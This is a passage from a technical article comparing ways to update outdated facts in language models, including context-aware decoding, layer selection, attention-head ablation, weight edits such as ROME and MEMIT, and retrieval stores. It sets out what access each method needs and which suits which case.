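| CaLE | 91.3 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| CaLE with CAD | 88.7 | 71.4 | 75.7 |

CaLE gained more than CAD when the context did not match the model's memory, and it avoided CAD's 11-point loss when context and memory agreed. Simply reading the answer from the best middle layer scored 70.8 percent overall, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reducing the influence of later layers. Yuan and colleagues chose the layer using 500 questions with known answers. They also propose choosing it without known answers, by finding where the context changes the hidden states most. Once the layer is chosen, CaLE needs no second pass while answering.

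Switching off attention heads has had more modest results. Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer after a ROME edit and a misleading prompt. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, but the new answer's rose only from 16.5 to 20.7 percent, so the old answer remained more likely.

### What access does each method need?

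The choice of method often depends on how much of the model a user can reach.

| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| Edit in the prompt, SCR, DeepEdit | Text in and text out |
| Fixed bonus for a name | A bias setting for individual tokens |
| ATBias | Probabilities at every step and a way to change them |
| CAD, DeCK | All the logits from two passes at every step |
| CaLE, silencing heads | The network's internal activity |
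| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, CoT2Edit | Weights that the user can change |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can meet all these requirements, given enough computing power. With a hosted model, subtraction is difficult even if the service returns probabilities for the few most likely tokens. A program could request one token at a time from two prompts and do the subtraction itself, but a 500-token reply would take 1,000 requests, and the new answer may be missing from the memory pass's list. Of the four new answers for which Bi and colleagues published logits, only "English" would have appeared in a top-ten list.

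Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. CAD and DeCK need both passes to continue from the same partial text, which is impossible if the service does not reveal the reasoning or let the user supply it. A fixed bias does not need that text, but users would still need to know whether it affects the hidden reasoning, the visible answer or both.

A fixed bias also acts throughout the reply, because it lacks the filter that ATBias uses to decide where to apply its bonus. A program can limit the harm by asking for the edited name in a separate short request and then removing the bias. But a program that already knows the new name can write it into the next step, as DecKER does, without adjusting the scores.

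### Which method suits which case?

If an open-weight model has one outdated fact, the first thing to try is stating the new fact in the prompt, using several wordings and asking some questions about the fact's consequences. If the model still gives the old answer, a decoding adjustment on the first token of the answer is easy to add and remove, and comparing the logits with and without the edit shows how strong the adjustment must be. CaLE is worth trying if labelled examples are available. A weight edit makes more sense when nobody can control the prompt, for instance when other people will download the model. Before releasing the edited model, its developers should test it on the new fact's consequences, unrelated questions and prompts that mention the old answer.

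A searchable store is the better choice when thousands of facts have changed. MEMIT had collapsed by 1,000 edits, and AlphaEdit rarely carried a change through to its consequences. With a store, finding the right edit matters more than raising its score. With 1,000 edits stored, SCR answered 76 percent of edited questions correctly when it retrieved one edit and 91 percent when it retrieved five. But retrieving more edits makes a name bonus riskier, because four of the five may be irrelevant and ATBias would add its bonus to the names in all of them. For multi-hop questions, a system can search again at each step, as DeepEdit does, or use a model trained as in CoT2Edit.

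Users of a closed API can put the new fact in the prompt and check the reasoning one step at a time. With recent models, stating the fact may be enough, especially in a fresh prompt.

If a system cannot check where its retrieved documents came from, CK-PLUG or Adaptive Regime Routing is the safer choice, although either will reject some genuine updates. CAD, CaLE and CoT2Edit would all make a planted falsehood more likely to reach the answer, and ROME would write it into the weights.
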